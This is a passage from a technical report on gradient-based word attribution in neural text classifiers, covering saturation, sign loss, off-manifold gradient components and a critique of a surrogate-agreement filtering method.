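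The norm is still correct as a measure of slope. Replacing "the" with "awful" lowers the logit by 2.25, and replacing "awful" with "the" raises it by 2.25. The norm is the same at both positions because it measures how much changing the word can change the logit, not which word the writer chose.

The tie doesn't depend on the classifier being linear. It also arises in the textbook classifier mentioned earlier, which averages the embeddings before a hidden layer. In general, if a network averages n embeddings into a vector m and passes m to any differentiable function h, the chain rule gives the gradient at word j as

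(1/n) ∇h(m),

where ∇h(m) is the gradient of h at the average. The expression depends on the text as a whole but not on j. Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, derive the same result for models that judge whether two passages have the same author. With averaging, they note, even punctuation gets as large a gradient as the words that carry the meaning. When the model instead compares tokens one by one and keeps only the best matches, most tokens receive no gradient at all.

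However, their models average the outputs of a large encoder, so the tie is at the encoder's last layer. It may not hold at the input embeddings, which analysts usually examine, because attention layers mix information between tokens before the averaging step, and each input embedding affects the final vectors differently.

A small change to the summing classifier shows how attention breaks the tie. Instead of adding the embeddings, let the classifier take a weighted average in which a word with embedding e has a weight proportional to exp(q · e), with q = (−0.5, 0). For the two-word text "the awful", the weights are 0.26 and 0.74. Moving a word now has two effects: it changes what the word adds to the average, and it changes how much weight the word gets. The gradient at word i becomes

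a_i [w + (w · e_i − s) q],

where a_i is the word's weight and s is the logit, the weighted average of the words' scores. The norms come to 0.14 for "the" and 1.03 for "awful". The word's own embedding has entered its gradient, through the weight and through the difference between its score and the average.

In a recurrent model such as an LSTM, a word's gradient also depends on its position and on what follows it. An LSTM updates its memory at each word, and the later updates determine how much of the earlier content survives. The gradient at an early word is therefore a product over all the later steps. In principle, this could make the gradient small even if the word is important. Li and colleagues found no such problem with "I hate the movie that I saw last night", where "hate" still stood out after seven or eight more steps.

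The counterexample shows that a ranking by norm depends entirely on the network's nonlinear parts, specifically those that treat words differently. In a network that is close to linear in its embeddings, the norm can fail to reflect a word's contribution at all. The counterexample doesn't show that the norm fails for BERT or an LSTM.

### For or against the class

A gradient's norm is never negative, so it can't separate words that support the predicted class from words that count against it. In a two-class classifier with a single logit, switching to the other class flips the logit's sign. This reverses every gradient but leaves its norm unchanged, so the word ranking is the same for "positive" and "negative".

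In an example from the Learning Interpretability Tool's tutorial, a small BERT-type classifier labels the sentence "a sometimes tedious film" as negative. Replacing "tedious" with "exciting" makes it predict "positive" with very high confidence. The replacement changes the signed scores a lot but hardly changes the gradient norms.

The loss of the sign is most serious when an analyst is investigating a mistake and wants to find the words that supported the right answer. Arras and colleagues observe that a low score is more likely to mark a stop word such as "the" than a word that contradicts the decision, so the analyst can't find these words by looking at the bottom of a ranking by norm.

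The norm's lack of a sign matters less for debugging. A developer who suspects that the name of a social group affects a toxicity classifier wants to find it near the top of the ranking whether it raises or lowers the score. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* answers the complaint about missing signs by pointing out that the norm was the most useful method it tested for finding shortcuts in BERT. An analyst can also recover the sign by deleting the few top-ranked words one at a time and rerunning the classifier, which takes little compute.

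### The word's own embedding

Gradient times input includes the word's embedding, but its score depends on which point the embeddings are measured from. The score estimates the effect of moving the word's embedding to the all-zero vector, which usually doesn't correspond to any word.

Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues (2025), in *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier*, encountered this problem in a network that classifies cancer pathology reports. They subtract the vocabulary's average embedding from each word's embedding before taking the dot product. The score then estimates the effect of replacing the word's embedding with the average one. The dot product, unlike the gradient's norm, needs a reference point, and the average seems more sensible than zero. If the average embedding in the summing classifier is (0.3, 0.1), the score for "awful" goes from −2 to −2.35, and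 the score for "the" changes sign, from 0.25 to −0.10.

Dhaubhadel and colleagues also point out that the dot product drops any part of the gradient at right angles to the embedding. They see no simple way to interpret that part, which would turn the embedding "toward some unknown location". They accept this loss because the method takes one or two seconds per report, while LIME took several minutes to produce stable results.

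How much of the gradient the dot product discards depends on the angle between the gradient and the embedding. If the two pointed in unrelated directions in 768 dimensions, the part along the embedding would hold on average 1/768 of the gradient's squared length, or 0.13 per cent. Training may well align them better. But the discarded part can matter for real substitutions even in two dimensions. The gradient at "slow" was (0, 2) and its embedding was (1, 0), so gradient times input is zero, although replacing "slow" with "brisk" has an estimated effect of −0.8.

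The norm measures the whole gradient, including any part that doesn't correspond to a change to a real word. I don't think either the norm or gradient times input is right in general. Gradient times input is suited to comparing a word with its absence, while the norm covers all possible replacements at once but doesn't show how large any particular one would be.

### Saturation

A word can matter a great deal and still have a gradient of zero. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) gives a one-variable example in which the output rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. The derivative is zero wherever the output is flat, even though the input is the only reason the output there is 1 and not 0.

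Suppose a unit detects harsh criticism and its output cannot exceed 1. In one review, "awful" and "dreadful" each add 1.5 to its input, for a total of 3. A slight change to either word leaves the output at 1, so the gradient through this unit has a norm of zero for both words. Gradient times input is therefore zero too. Deleting one of the words also leaves the output at 1, because the other still supplies 1.5. Integrated gradients from an all-zero baseline gives each word 0.5, because it also samples smaller inputs, where the output is still rising.

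Saturation also means that the norm doesn't limit how much a substitution can change the output. If "superb" adds −3 to the same unit and the output has no lower limit, replacing "awful" with "superb" takes the output from 1 to −1.5, even though the norm was zero before the substitution.

The Learning Interpretability Tool's tutorial warns that saturated words are hard to tell from irrelevant ones. Saturation of the final sigmoid doesn't change the ranking, though, because it scales all the word gradients in a text equally. Only saturation inside the network can change the order, because it can affect some words more than others.

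### Sensitivity and contribution

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, distinguish sensitivity from saliency, which this report calls contribution. Sensitivity is how much the output changes when the input changes, and contribution is the effect a word actually had on the prediction. Bastings and Filippova class the gradient norm as a measure of sensitivity, and gradient times input and integrated gradients as measures of contribution.

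*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) illustrates the difference with a regression model. Three of the model's inputs have linear effects, and the plain gradient gives each a score close to 1 whatever the input's value, just as every word in the summing classifier scores 1.118. In *Is Saliency Really Captured by Gradient?*, Yasin, Hare and Marcu (2024) report experiments in which gradients did not reliably find the important features.

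Li and colleagues had already found a case in text. They gave a simple recurrent network the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". The derivatives were large for the second clause and negligible for "I hate the movie", but the network classified the sentence as very negative. It confidently classified the second clause alone as positive, so it must have relied on the first clause when classifying the full sentence. They conclude that first derivatives may be too rough an approximation for highly nonlinear networks. Saturation would produce the same pattern, although they did not test for it.

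Whether this counts against the norm depends on what the analyst wants to know. Sensitivity is the right measure for checking how easily an attacker could change a verdict or choosing which substitutions to try with HotFlip, while explaining to a customer why a review counted as negative requires contribution. Most of the uses that motivate word rankings are closer to explanation, and for these the norm works only if the network is most sensitive at the words that contributed most. That is plausible for a planted trigger or a strong shortcut, because training has made the output depend heavily on that token. But it is an assumption about the trained network, and the definition of the norm doesn't guarantee it.

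### How closely a gradient can predict contribution

Estimates of contribution are also first-order, so they could be badly wrong for a change as large as removing a word. Zhao, He and colleagues measured this error in *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (August 2026), but they studied reasoning chains (the intermediate steps a language model writes before its answer), not text classifiers. They also worked with a token's internal representation at a given layer, not its input embedding.

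Shrinking one token's representation at one layer by a chosen fraction should, to first order, lower the log-probability of the correct answer by that fraction times the dot product of the gradient and the representation. In a test on eight chains of school mathematics with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the median fall was within about 10 per cent of this prediction. That result covers only the quarter of token and layer combinations with the largest effects in each chain, and a median can hide large individual errors. In theory, the error can grow with the square of the representation's length and with the curvature of the model's output.

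The estimates also preserved much of the ranking. Zhao and colleagues found that 72 per cent of the tokens in the top 30 per cent by the estimate were also in the top 30 per cent by the exact intervention, compared with the 30 per cent expected by chance. For the top half, the overlap was 81 per cent.

They then used token scores to shorten reasoning chains and trained models on the shortened chains. With their full method, accuracy on the mathematics problems fell by 2.4 percentage points for one 7-billion-parameter model and 1.3 for another. It fell by 11.9 and 9.2 points when they scored tokens by the L1 norm of the gradient at a single layer. Multiplying the gradient by the representation can't explain the whole gap, because the full method also combines many layers and adds a second score for how much each token helps on its own.

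## The part of a gradient that points away from the data

The gradient norm counts slopes in every direction equally, including directions in which no two real texts differ. The training data therefore don't determine the slopes in those directions. Melamed and Caruana argue that these slopes tend to be large and come mainly from the network's random initial weights. Their argument builds on a theorem about small networks, and experiments with images support part of it.

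### Splitting the gradient in two

A text of n words with p-dimensional embeddings is a point in a space of d = np dimensions. For the film-review classifier mentioned earlier, which uses 64 numbers per word, d is 32,000. Suppose all texts lie in a flat subspace through the origin with only d − ℓ dimensions, called the data subspace. The other ℓ dimensions are at right angles to it, and no text extends into them.

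The gradient g of the logit at a text is then the sum of two projections. The on-manifold part, g_on, lies in the data subspace, and the off-manifold part, g_off, is at right angles to it. ("Manifold" is the general term for a lower-dimensional surface, which may be curved.) By Pythagoras' theorem, their squared lengths add up to the squared norm:

|g|² = |g_on|² + |g_off|².

For example, suppose the inputs are two-dimensional and their two coordinates are always equal, so the data lie on a diagonal line. If the gradient is (2, 0), its on-manifold part is (1, 1) and its off-manifold part is (1, −1). Each part has a squared norm of 2, and the full gradient has a squared norm of 4.

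Melamed and Caruana's on-manifold and off-manifold coordinates are measured along rotated axes, so they don't correspond to individual embedding dimensions. In the example, the gradient's first entry contributes to both parts. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees puts each part in its own coordinate and turns (2, 0) into (1.41, −1.41). An analyst therefore can't remove the off-manifold part by crossing out some of an embedding's 64 numbers.

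The split applies to the gradient of the whole text, so for a single word, the squared lengths of the two parts may not add up to the squared length of the word's gradient. Suppose the two coordinates in the example belong to two words with one-number embeddings. The second word's gradient is 0, but its on-manifold part is 1 and its off-manifold part is −1, so their squared lengths add up to 2. The squared lengths are guaranteed to add up correctly for every word only if the data subspace restricts each word's embedding separately.

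The off-manifold part has no effect on first-order estimates for real texts. If two texts x and x′ both lie in the data subspace, so does the difference between them, and

g · (x′ − x) = g_on · (x′ − x).

g_off therefore does not affect the HotFlip estimate for any word swap that produces another text in the data subspace. It also does not affect gradient times input summed over the whole text, although the scores of single words can contain off-manifold amounts that cancel in the sum. The norm always includes g_off, so if g_off is large, the norm partly measures sensitivity to changes that cannot occur in any text.

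### Why training leaves the off-manifold part alone

The theory comes from Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*. They wanted to explain adversarial examples, inputs that a tiny and apparently meaningless change pushes into the wrong class. Their network resembles the toy network that classified "I hate the movie", without the constant in the output layer. It has m hidden units and computes

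N(x) = u₁ max(0, w₁ · x) + … + u_m max(0, w_m · x).

Here w_i is the list of d weights in hidden unit i, and u_i is that unit's output weight. The function max(0, ·) is called ReLU. Each entry of w_i starts as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/d. Each u_i is set at random to 1/√m or −1/√m and stays fixed.

Training changes only the w_i. For a training input x with label y, which is 1 or −1, the loss is log(1 + e^(−yN(x))). If unit i is active, meaning that w_i · x is positive, the derivative of this loss with respect to w_i is

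−y s u_i x, where s = 1/(1 + e^(yN(x))).

The derivative is a single number times x, and that number is zero if the unit is inactive. Each step of gradient descent on one input therefore adds a multiple of x to w_i, and a step on several inputs adds a sum of their multiples. All these inputs lie in the data subspace, so the sums do too. The part of w_i at right angles to that subspace therefore keeps its random starting value throughout training.

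For example, suppose the data vary only in the first of two coordinates, and a single hidden unit with output weight 1 starts at w = (0.3, 0.9). For the training input (2, 0) with label 1, the logit is 0.6, which makes s about 0.35, so a step with a learning rate of 1 adds (0.71, 0) to the weight. Suppose later, smaller steps bring it to (1.2, 0.9). Its squared length is then 1.44 + 0.81 = 2.25, and 0.81 of that, or 36 per cent, comes from the second coordinate, which still has its random starting value.

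At any input that activates the unit, the gradient is w, so the gradient norm is 1.5. If w had started at (0.3, −0.2), training would have made the same updates, because the second coordinate of w never affects the output on the data. w would have ended at (1.2, −0.2), with a norm of 1.22. The two networks give the same logit for every possible data point, but their gradient norms differ.

### How large the leftover part is

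At an input x₀ in the data subspace, the off-manifold gradient is the sum of u_i ŵ_i over the active units, where ŵ_i is the frozen part of w_i. Each ŵ_i has ℓ random coordinates with variance 1/d, and multiplying by u_i divides that variance by m. With k active units, the average squared length of the sum is kℓ/(md). Theorem 4.1 of Melamed and colleagues turns this average into a guarantee. With probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16) over the random start,

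|g_off| ≥ √(kℓ / (2md)).

The bound depends on the share of hidden units that are active at x₀ (k/m) and the share of input dimensions in which the data do not vary (ℓ/d). If half the units are active and ℓ/d is 0.8, about what Melamed and Caruana estimate for their film reviews, the bound is √(0.5 × 0.8 / 2) ≈ 0.45. A matching upper bound in the same paper is twice as large, 0.89.

Whether 0.45 is large depends on the scale of the inputs. Melamed and Caruana assume that two inputs are typically about √d apart, which is 100 when d = 10,000. Moving in a straight line from a text with logit −2 to one with logit 2 then requires an average slope of only 0.04. The off-manifold slope is more than ten times as steep. This comparison is suggestive at best, because the on-manifold gradient at a particular text could be much larger than the average along one path.

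A steep slope could also flatten out after a very short distance, so Melamed and colleagues prove separately that a single off-manifold direction can flip the decision at any input in the data subspace, if the step is long enough. That theorem describes a trend as d grows and is less informative at ordinary sizes. Its conditions allow at most 17 hidden units when d is 10,000 and ℓ is 8,000. If a quarter of those units are active and can push towards the other class, and the logit is 2, the step guaranteed to flip the decision has a length of about 101, while the input has a length of about 100. Melamed and colleagues call the limit on hidden units a technical limitation of their proof, and Theorem 4.1 doesn't have this limit.

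A word ranking is affected more by how much the off-manifold part varies from word to word than by its total size. If the data subspace restricts each word separately and leaves 51 of its 64 dimensions unused, the squared off-manifold length varies between words with a standard deviation of about 20 per cent of its average, so it adds a similar amount to every squared norm. If that average is 1, two words with squared on-manifold lengths of 0.1 and 0.3 would come out in the wrong order in about a quarter of retrained networks, but words with 0.1 and 1.1 would almost never swap. In this idealised case, chance mainly reorders words with similar on-manifold lengths. It could change the ranking more if some positions had many more unused dimensions than others.

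### Shrinking the leftover part

Developers can make the off-manifold part of the gradient smaller without changing the data. In the theory of Melamed and colleagues, this part is proportional to the spread of the starting weights, so halving the spread halves it.

L2 regularization also shrinks the off-manifold part. It adds a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights to the loss, which pulls every weight towards zero at each step. Fitting the data can restore the on-manifold weights, but nothing restores the off-manifold ones. After T steps with learning rate η, they have been multiplied by (1 − ηλ)^T. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.001, 10,000 steps leave 37 per cent of their original size. In the two-dimensional example, the leftover 0.9 would become 0.33, and its share of the squared length would fall from 36 to 7 per cent if the first coordinate still ended at 1.2.

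Melamed and colleagues tested smaller starting weights in three-layer networks, which the theorems do not cover. One dataset was random points from a 28-dimensional sphere in a 784-dimensional space, and the other was MNIST images of handwritten digits, projected onto 32 dimensions. For 200 random points from each dataset, they searched for the smallest change that flipped the decision. When the first layer started with smaller weights, it took a larger change off the data subspace to flip a decision, but the change needed within the subspace stayed almost the same.

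### Which assumptions matter

Theorem 4.1 assumes that the data lie exactly in a linear subspace and that the network has one hidden layer, no bias terms and fixed output weights. It also assumes that the initial weights are drawn from a normal distribution and trained with plain or stochastic gradient descent, without regularization.

Part of the argument also holds for less restricted networks. In a deeper network whose first layer is fully connected, with or without bias terms, backpropagation still makes every update to a first-layer weight vector a multiple of the input, so the off-manifold part of those weights never changes. However, the later layers affect the size of the resulting gradient, so the theorem's formula no longer applies as it stands.

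The choice of training algorithm matters more. Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, rescales each coordinate of an update separately. If the data lie along the direction (0.8, 0.6), Adam's first step is nearly equal in both coordinates, so it points away from that direction.

The data must also be flat for the weights to stay frozen in some directions. A circle in the plane is one-dimensional, but its points span both dimensions, so training on them leaves no direction frozen. Melamed and colleagues pose the case of curved manifolds as an open problem. Real data are also only approximately flat. In MNIST, 153 of the 784 directions account for 95 per cent of the variance, as do 216 of 3,072 in the colour photographs of CIFAR-10. The data still vary slightly in most of the other directions, so the weights there change slowly instead of staying frozen.

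Two works suggest that the mechanism survives in a weaker form. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) reports that training leaves many combinations of weights in small networks almost unchanged. The effect depends on structure in the inputs and hardly at all on the labels, and it nearly disappears when the inputs are pure noise images.

Kang, Richards and Sabatini (2026), in *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation*, apply the same reasoning to hidden layers, where each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. In an image network trained on CIFAR-10, they found that training concentrated the gradients in relatively few directions, close to those in which the layer's outputs varied. They emphasise how well the gradient lines up with the data, because the learned part came to account for much of the gradient in their network. But capturing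 the gradients took substantially more directions than capturing the outputs. They attribute this partly to changes in the layer's outputs during training and partly to the later layers, which can give weight to directions in which the outputs vary little.

### Why retrained networks disagree off the manifold

Suppose a developer trains two networks on the same data from independent random starts. Each network's off-manifold gradient is a sum of random Gaussian vectors that training never changed. Each sum is equally likely to point in any direction within the ℓ off-manifold dimensions, and the two directions are independent.

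As with the random word directions in an earlier section, the cosine between them averages zero. The squared cosines between a random direction and ℓ perpendicular axes add up to 1, so each averages 1/ℓ, and the typical size of the cosine is

1/√ℓ.

For ℓ = 8,000 this is 0.011, which puts the two gradients within about 0.6 degrees of a right angle.

The on-manifold parts come from the same data, so they may well agree. If they agree exactly and the off-manifold parts are equally long, the cosine between the two full gradients is almost exactly the on-manifold share of the squared norm. Agreement between retrained networks can therefore indicate how much of a gradient lies on the manifold, even when the data subspace is unknown. Melamed and Caruana use this to filter words, as the next section explains.

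Melamed and Caruana state the near-perpendicularity as Theorem 3.1. Under the theorem, the dot product of the two off-manifold gradients has an absolute value of at least √(2ℓ)/d with probability at most e^(−ℓ/16) + 2e^(−m/2). This bound would be tiny for a large network, but the printed proof contains an error. Each output weight is ±1/√m, so multiplying one from each network gives ±1/m, where the proof has 1/m². With the correct factor, the dot product has a standard deviation of √(k₁k₂ℓ)/(md), where k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of active units in the two networks. If half the units are active in each, the threshold is only 2.8 standard deviations from zero, and the dot product exceeds it in absolute value about 0.5 per cent of the time, however large ℓ and m are. Changing the output weights to ±1/m would not fix the argument, because the gradients would then shrink as the network grew. Their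 preprint has no later version with a correction.

The error makes little practical difference, because the 1/√ℓ scale follows from the symmetry of the random start without the faulty step. With ℓ = 8,000, the chance that the cosine exceeds 0.056 in absolute value, five times its typical value, is below one in a million.

### What image classifiers show

Image researchers have measured directly how much of a gradient lies along the data. In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) needed images with a known manifold, so they trained an autoencoder on MNIST. An autoencoder is a network that compresses each image into a few numbers and rebuilds it from them. They then generated new digits from random sets of ten numbers. These images all lie on a curved ten-dimensional surface in 1,024-dimensional pixel space. The tangent space at each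 image, the flat space that best fits the surface there, takes the place of the data subspace.

They trained a classifier on these digits to more than 99 per cent test accuracy and projected the gradient of the predicted class's logit onto the tangent space. They then divided the length of the projection by the length of the whole gradient. Squaring this ratio gives the approximate share of the gradient's squared norm that lies in the tangent space.

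| Vector | Fraction of length in tangent space | Approximate share of squared norm |
|---|---|---|
| Random vector | 0.10 | 1% |
| Gradient, standard training | 0.31 | 10% |
| Gradient times input, pixel by pixel | 0.40 | 16% |
| Gradient, adversarial training | 0.68 | 46% |

The standard gradient is much better aligned with the data than a random vector, but about 90 per cent of its squared norm is still off-manifold. Bordt and colleagues repeated the comparison on five more datasets, including chest X-rays and photographs of retinas. For the photographs and medical images, they had to estimate the manifold. On all six datasets, the standard gradient was better aligned than a random vector, but less well aligned than integrated gradients, gradient times input or SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients at many noisy copies of an image.

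These measurements support the claim that the off-manifold part is large, but they don't show that it comes from the random initialization. During training, alignment began at chance, rose quickly and then fell as the network fitted the labels more closely. If the off-manifold part had stayed fixed, alignment could have fallen only if the on-manifold part shrank, which seems unlikely while a classifier is becoming more confident. It seems more likely that training added to the off-manifold part. The theory doesn't rule this out here, because the manifold was curved and the network was trained with Adam.

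Good accuracy does not prevent the problem either. Bordt and colleagues construct a dataset on which a classifier makes no test errors, but its gradient lies in the tangent space for about half the inputs and is at right angles to it for the other half.

Bordt and colleagues also asked people to compare pictures of the scores without telling them what the pictures were. In 600 comparisons, participants called the tangent part more structured 580 times and never chose the off-manifold part. For CIFAR-10, participants judged that gradient times input highlighted the object better than the plain gradient in 217 of 300 comparisons, and preferred the plain gradient in 36. These judgments are evidence that an explanation is plausible, but not that it is faithful to the classifier. Bordt and colleagues note that even a random vector from the tangent space looks structured, though it has nothing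 to do with the classifier. They regard alignment with the manifold as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation.

Peng, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, found even weaker alignment in standard face classifiers, where the loss gradients were only slightly better aligned with an estimated image manifold than random vectors were. They measured this on artificial images during a simulated privacy attack, so the result may not carry over to ordinary photographs.

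*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) connects the two parts of the gradient to robustness. It compares the average squared change in the output when small random noise is added to an input with the change when only the off-manifold part of that noise is added. To first order, the ratio of the second change to the first is |g_off|²/|g|², the off-manifold share of the gradient's squared norm, which is 0.36 in the two-dimensional example. A classifier is therefore relatively insensitive to off-manifold noise exactly when its gradient lies mostly on the manifold.

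They tested this on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, a standard image network, using an autoencoder to estimate the manifold. They trained networks with various types and strengths of robustness regularization, using ten random seeds. With little or no regularization, off-manifold changes affected the output more than on-manifold changes did. Stronger regularization at first reduced only the off-manifold sensitivity. Beyond a certain strength, on-manifold sensitivity also fell, and accuracy dropped steeply.

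Srinivas and colleagues explain this order with the Pythagorean identity. The squared gradient norm equals |g_on|² + |g_off|², so a penalty on it penalizes both parts. Reducing the on-manifold part makes it harder to tell the classes apart, but reducing the off-manifold part does not worsen the fit to the training data. They acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof that robust training works this way. Their result is consistent with the effect of L2 regularization in the theory of Melamed and colleagues, and it suggests that the off-manifold share depends heavily on the training method.

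Even a gradient that lies entirely on the manifold can include directions unrelated to the label. In photographs of cats and dogs, the background varies, so changes to it stay on the manifold. Srinivas and colleagues therefore distinguish the data manifold from a smaller signal manifold, which contains only the variation that helps identify the class, and prove that the gradients of an ideal classifier lie on the signal manifold. The gradients of actual classifiers do not lie entirely on it. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) cites a 2019 finding by Stutz and colleagues that adversarial examples also exist on the data manifold, so removing the off-manifold part of a gradient would not remove everything misleading in it.

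## Filtering words by gradient size and by agreement between retrained models

An analyst usually doesn't know a text classifier's data subspace and so can't project a gradient onto it. But if the theory in the previous section holds, the off-manifold part of the gradient should be long and should point in unrelated directions in networks trained from different random starts. Melamed and Caruana use both properties to choose the words for an explanation. Their method discards the words with the largest gradients, which an ordinary ranking by norm puts first.

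### How the filter works

The analyst first trains several surrogate classifiers, copies that learn from the same data but start from different random weights. For each text, the method then takes five steps:

1. Compute the word gradients of the original classifier.
2. Compute the word gradients of every surrogate for the same text.
3. Discard each word whose gradient norm in the original classifier is not below a threshold T.
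4. For each remaining word, compute the cosine between its gradient in the original and its gradient in each surrogate, drop the signs, and take the average.
5. Return the k words with the highest averages.

With t surrogates, the score of word j in step 4 is

α_j = (|cos(g_j, g_j¹)| + … + |cos(g_j, g_jᵗ)|) / t,

where g_j is the word's gradient in the original classifier and g_jⁱ is its gradient in surrogate i. The norm plays no part after step 3. There is no lower limit either, so a word whose gradient is almost zero can come out on top if the surrogates agree on its direction.

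Melamed and Caruana recommend the method to companies whose training procedure is hard to change, because it only repeats the existing training a few times. They don't state how many surrogates they used.

They suggest a threshold of the order of 1/√p, which is 0.125 for 64-dimensional embeddings. Since "of the order of" allows any constant factor, they advise the analyst to plot the norms and look for a gap. In both demonstrations they used 0.1, applied to norms "normalized using L∞ norm", which probably means dividing each word's norm by the largest one in the text. If so, the word with the largest gradient in each text has a normalized norm of 1, and the filter always discards it, regardless of how the classifier works.

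### A five-word example

Suppose a classifier labels the sentence "Seagal ruins a decent story" as negative, and the analyst has two surrogates, A and B. The analyst divides each gradient norm by the largest one and applies a threshold of 0.1. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Word | Gradient norm | Norm ÷ largest | Cosine with A | Cosine with B | Average absolute cosine | Rank by norm | Rank after filter |
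|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagal | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.05 | −0.11 | 0.08 | 1 | discarded |
| ruins | 1.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 2 | discarded |
| decent | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.60 | −0.50 | 0.55 | 3 | 2 |
| story | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.10 | 4 | 3 |
| a | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 5 | 1 |

The method was designed for cases like "Seagal", whose gradient is the longest in the sentence but points in a different direction from the surrogates' gradients. Its length may therefore be an accident of training. The filter also discards "ruins", on which all three classifiers largely agree, because it never computes a cosine for a word above the threshold. The word "a" ranks first even though the logit hardly depends on it.

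Taking the absolute value also makes opposing gradients count as agreement. At "decent", surrogate B's gradient points more against the original's than along it, so replacements that raise the logit in one classifier will tend to lower it in the other. If the signs were kept, the average would be 0.05 instead of 0.55. The theory gives no reason to drop the signs, since on-manifold parts that come from the same data should also agree in sign.

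Dropping the signs also means that chance alone produces a positive score. For two unrelated directions in 64 dimensions, the average absolute cosine is √(2/(64π)), or about 0.10. With five surrogates and a text of 100 words, the best score among random gradients would be roughly 0.2. Anyone using the filter would need to know whether the top words scored well above 0.2, but Melamed and Caruana don't report the scores.

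### A film review and a malicious script

The first demonstration uses an LSTM that classifies IMDB reviews. Melamed and Caruana took its design and settings from a public Kaggle notebook and trained it for 50 passes through the data.

They used principal component analysis (PCA) to test whether the reviews lie near a flat subspace. PCA finds perpendicular directions in the data and orders them by how much the data vary along each one. The first 4,000 of the 32,000 directions accounted for 95 per cent of the variance and the first 6,000 for practically all of it, so the reviews appeared not to vary along the other 26,000 or so.

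They then plotted the gradient norms of the words in one review and saw a gap at about 0.1. By their description, many words fell below that value, most had norms in a middle range, and a few had larger norms. If the middle range lies above 0.1, the filter discards most of the review before it compares any directions.

They chose a negative review of an action film with Steven Seagal. The reviewer complains of a poor story line and an impossible plot, and ends by giving the film 1 on a scale of 1 to 10.

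The second demonstration applies their detector of malicious PowerShell scripts, with the same threshold, to a script that downloads a text file from a remote server, converts it into code and runs it. For both inputs, they highlighted the top ten words by norm and the top ten by their own method, and added pictures from LIME and SHAP.

| Method | Film review | PowerShell script |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | Words that are neutral even in context | The first few tokens, which set up network security |
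| LIME | "plot" and "acting" marked as negative, and a sentiment given to "gets" and "getting" | Neutral coding phrases and standard placeholder names |
| SHAP | Mostly neutral words | Standard phrases, a hyphen, a dot and neutral words |
| New method | Words from phrases such as "poor story" and "impossible plot" | "URI", "Convert", "FromBase64String", "UTF8" and "Invoke-Expression" |

The highlighted parts match the script's purpose. It needs "URI" to fetch the file, the conversion terms to turn it into code, and "Invoke-Expression" to run it. A security analyst would probably find these terms far more useful than a highlighted setup line.

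### Apt words as evidence

The paper contains one review and one script, and reports no score over a larger set of texts. Melamed and Caruana judge each ranking by how apt its words look, which tests plausibility but not faithfulness.

Melamed and Caruana's judgments also depend on the method. They count "impossible plot" as a success for their filter but call it a mistake when LIME marks "plot" as negative. A reader could defend both verdicts, since "plot" is neutral alone and unfavourable after "impossible", but then the same allowance for context should apply to LIME.

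Some of the supposed errors could be correct. In this review, "gets" introduces the rating, and some classifiers rely heavily on ratings, as mentioned in the first section. In the script, LIME picked out two placeholders that the developers' preprocessing had put in place of private user information. If such placeholders were more common in one class of the training scripts, the detector could have learned to use them as a shortcut, and LIME would then have found a fault that a developer wants to know about.

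Melamed and Caruana also observe that LIME and SHAP selected several of the words with large gradient norms. They regard this as a shared weakness and write that both methods can be shown, in simple cases, to be biased towards the same misleading directions, but they don't include the analysis. However, LIME and SHAP score words by leaving them out and don't use gradients. If removing a word changes the output and its gradient is also large, the simplest conclusion is that the classifier used the word. This isn't certain, since a text with missing words may be unlike anything in the training data, but the overlap supports using the norm at least as much as it counts against it.

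### One word's share of the gradient

The demonstrations can't justify the filter, and the theory could do so only if it predicted which words have large off-manifold gradients. But the theorem of Melamed and colleagues applies only to the gradient of the whole text.

For the film reviews, the guaranteed off-manifold length was about 0.45. Spread evenly over a review's 500 words, this gives each word 0.45/√500, or 0.02. The expected length is somewhat higher, at about 0.028 per word. Both per-word figures are far below 0.125, which is 1/√p for these embeddings. If the threshold were an absolute 0.125, it would let a typical word's random part through.

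The filter has a worse problem when the off-manifold part is spread evenly across words. Suppose every word's gradient has an off-manifold part of length 0.028, and the surrogates agree perfectly on the on-manifold part and not at all on the rest. Agreement on a word then equals the on-manifold share of its gradient's squared norm.

| On-manifold length | Gradient norm | Approximate cosine with a surrogate |
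|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.030 | 0.11 |
| 0.03 | 0.041 | 0.53 |
| 0.10 | 0.104 | 0.93 |

The surrogates agree most on the words with the largest gradient norms. When every word's gradient has the same amount of noise, a large norm is a sign of a strong on-manifold part, so the filter discards the best candidates. Ranking by norm would work well in this case without any surrogates.

The filter helps only if the off-manifold part of the gradient is much larger at some words than at others. Melamed and Caruana expect this part to stay relatively large when they split the gradient by word, but they don't explain why it would be concentrated at particular words. In the theory, it is concentrated wherever the data leave the most dimensions unused.

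### Where the unused dimensions can be

At any one position in a text, the embeddings of a vocabulary larger than p normally span all p dimensions. A direction v at that position is off the manifold only if it is at right angles to the embedding of every word that can appear there. In the earlier two-dimensional example, "slow" had the embedding (1, 0) and "dull" had (0.8, 0.3). The direction (0, 1) is at right angles to "slow" but has a dot product of 0.3 with "dull", so no direction is at right angles to both. Any two words span the plane unless one embedding is a multiple of the other. Similarly, 64 words span a 64-dimensional space unless one embedding is a linear combination of the others, and classifiers have vocabularies of thousands of words.

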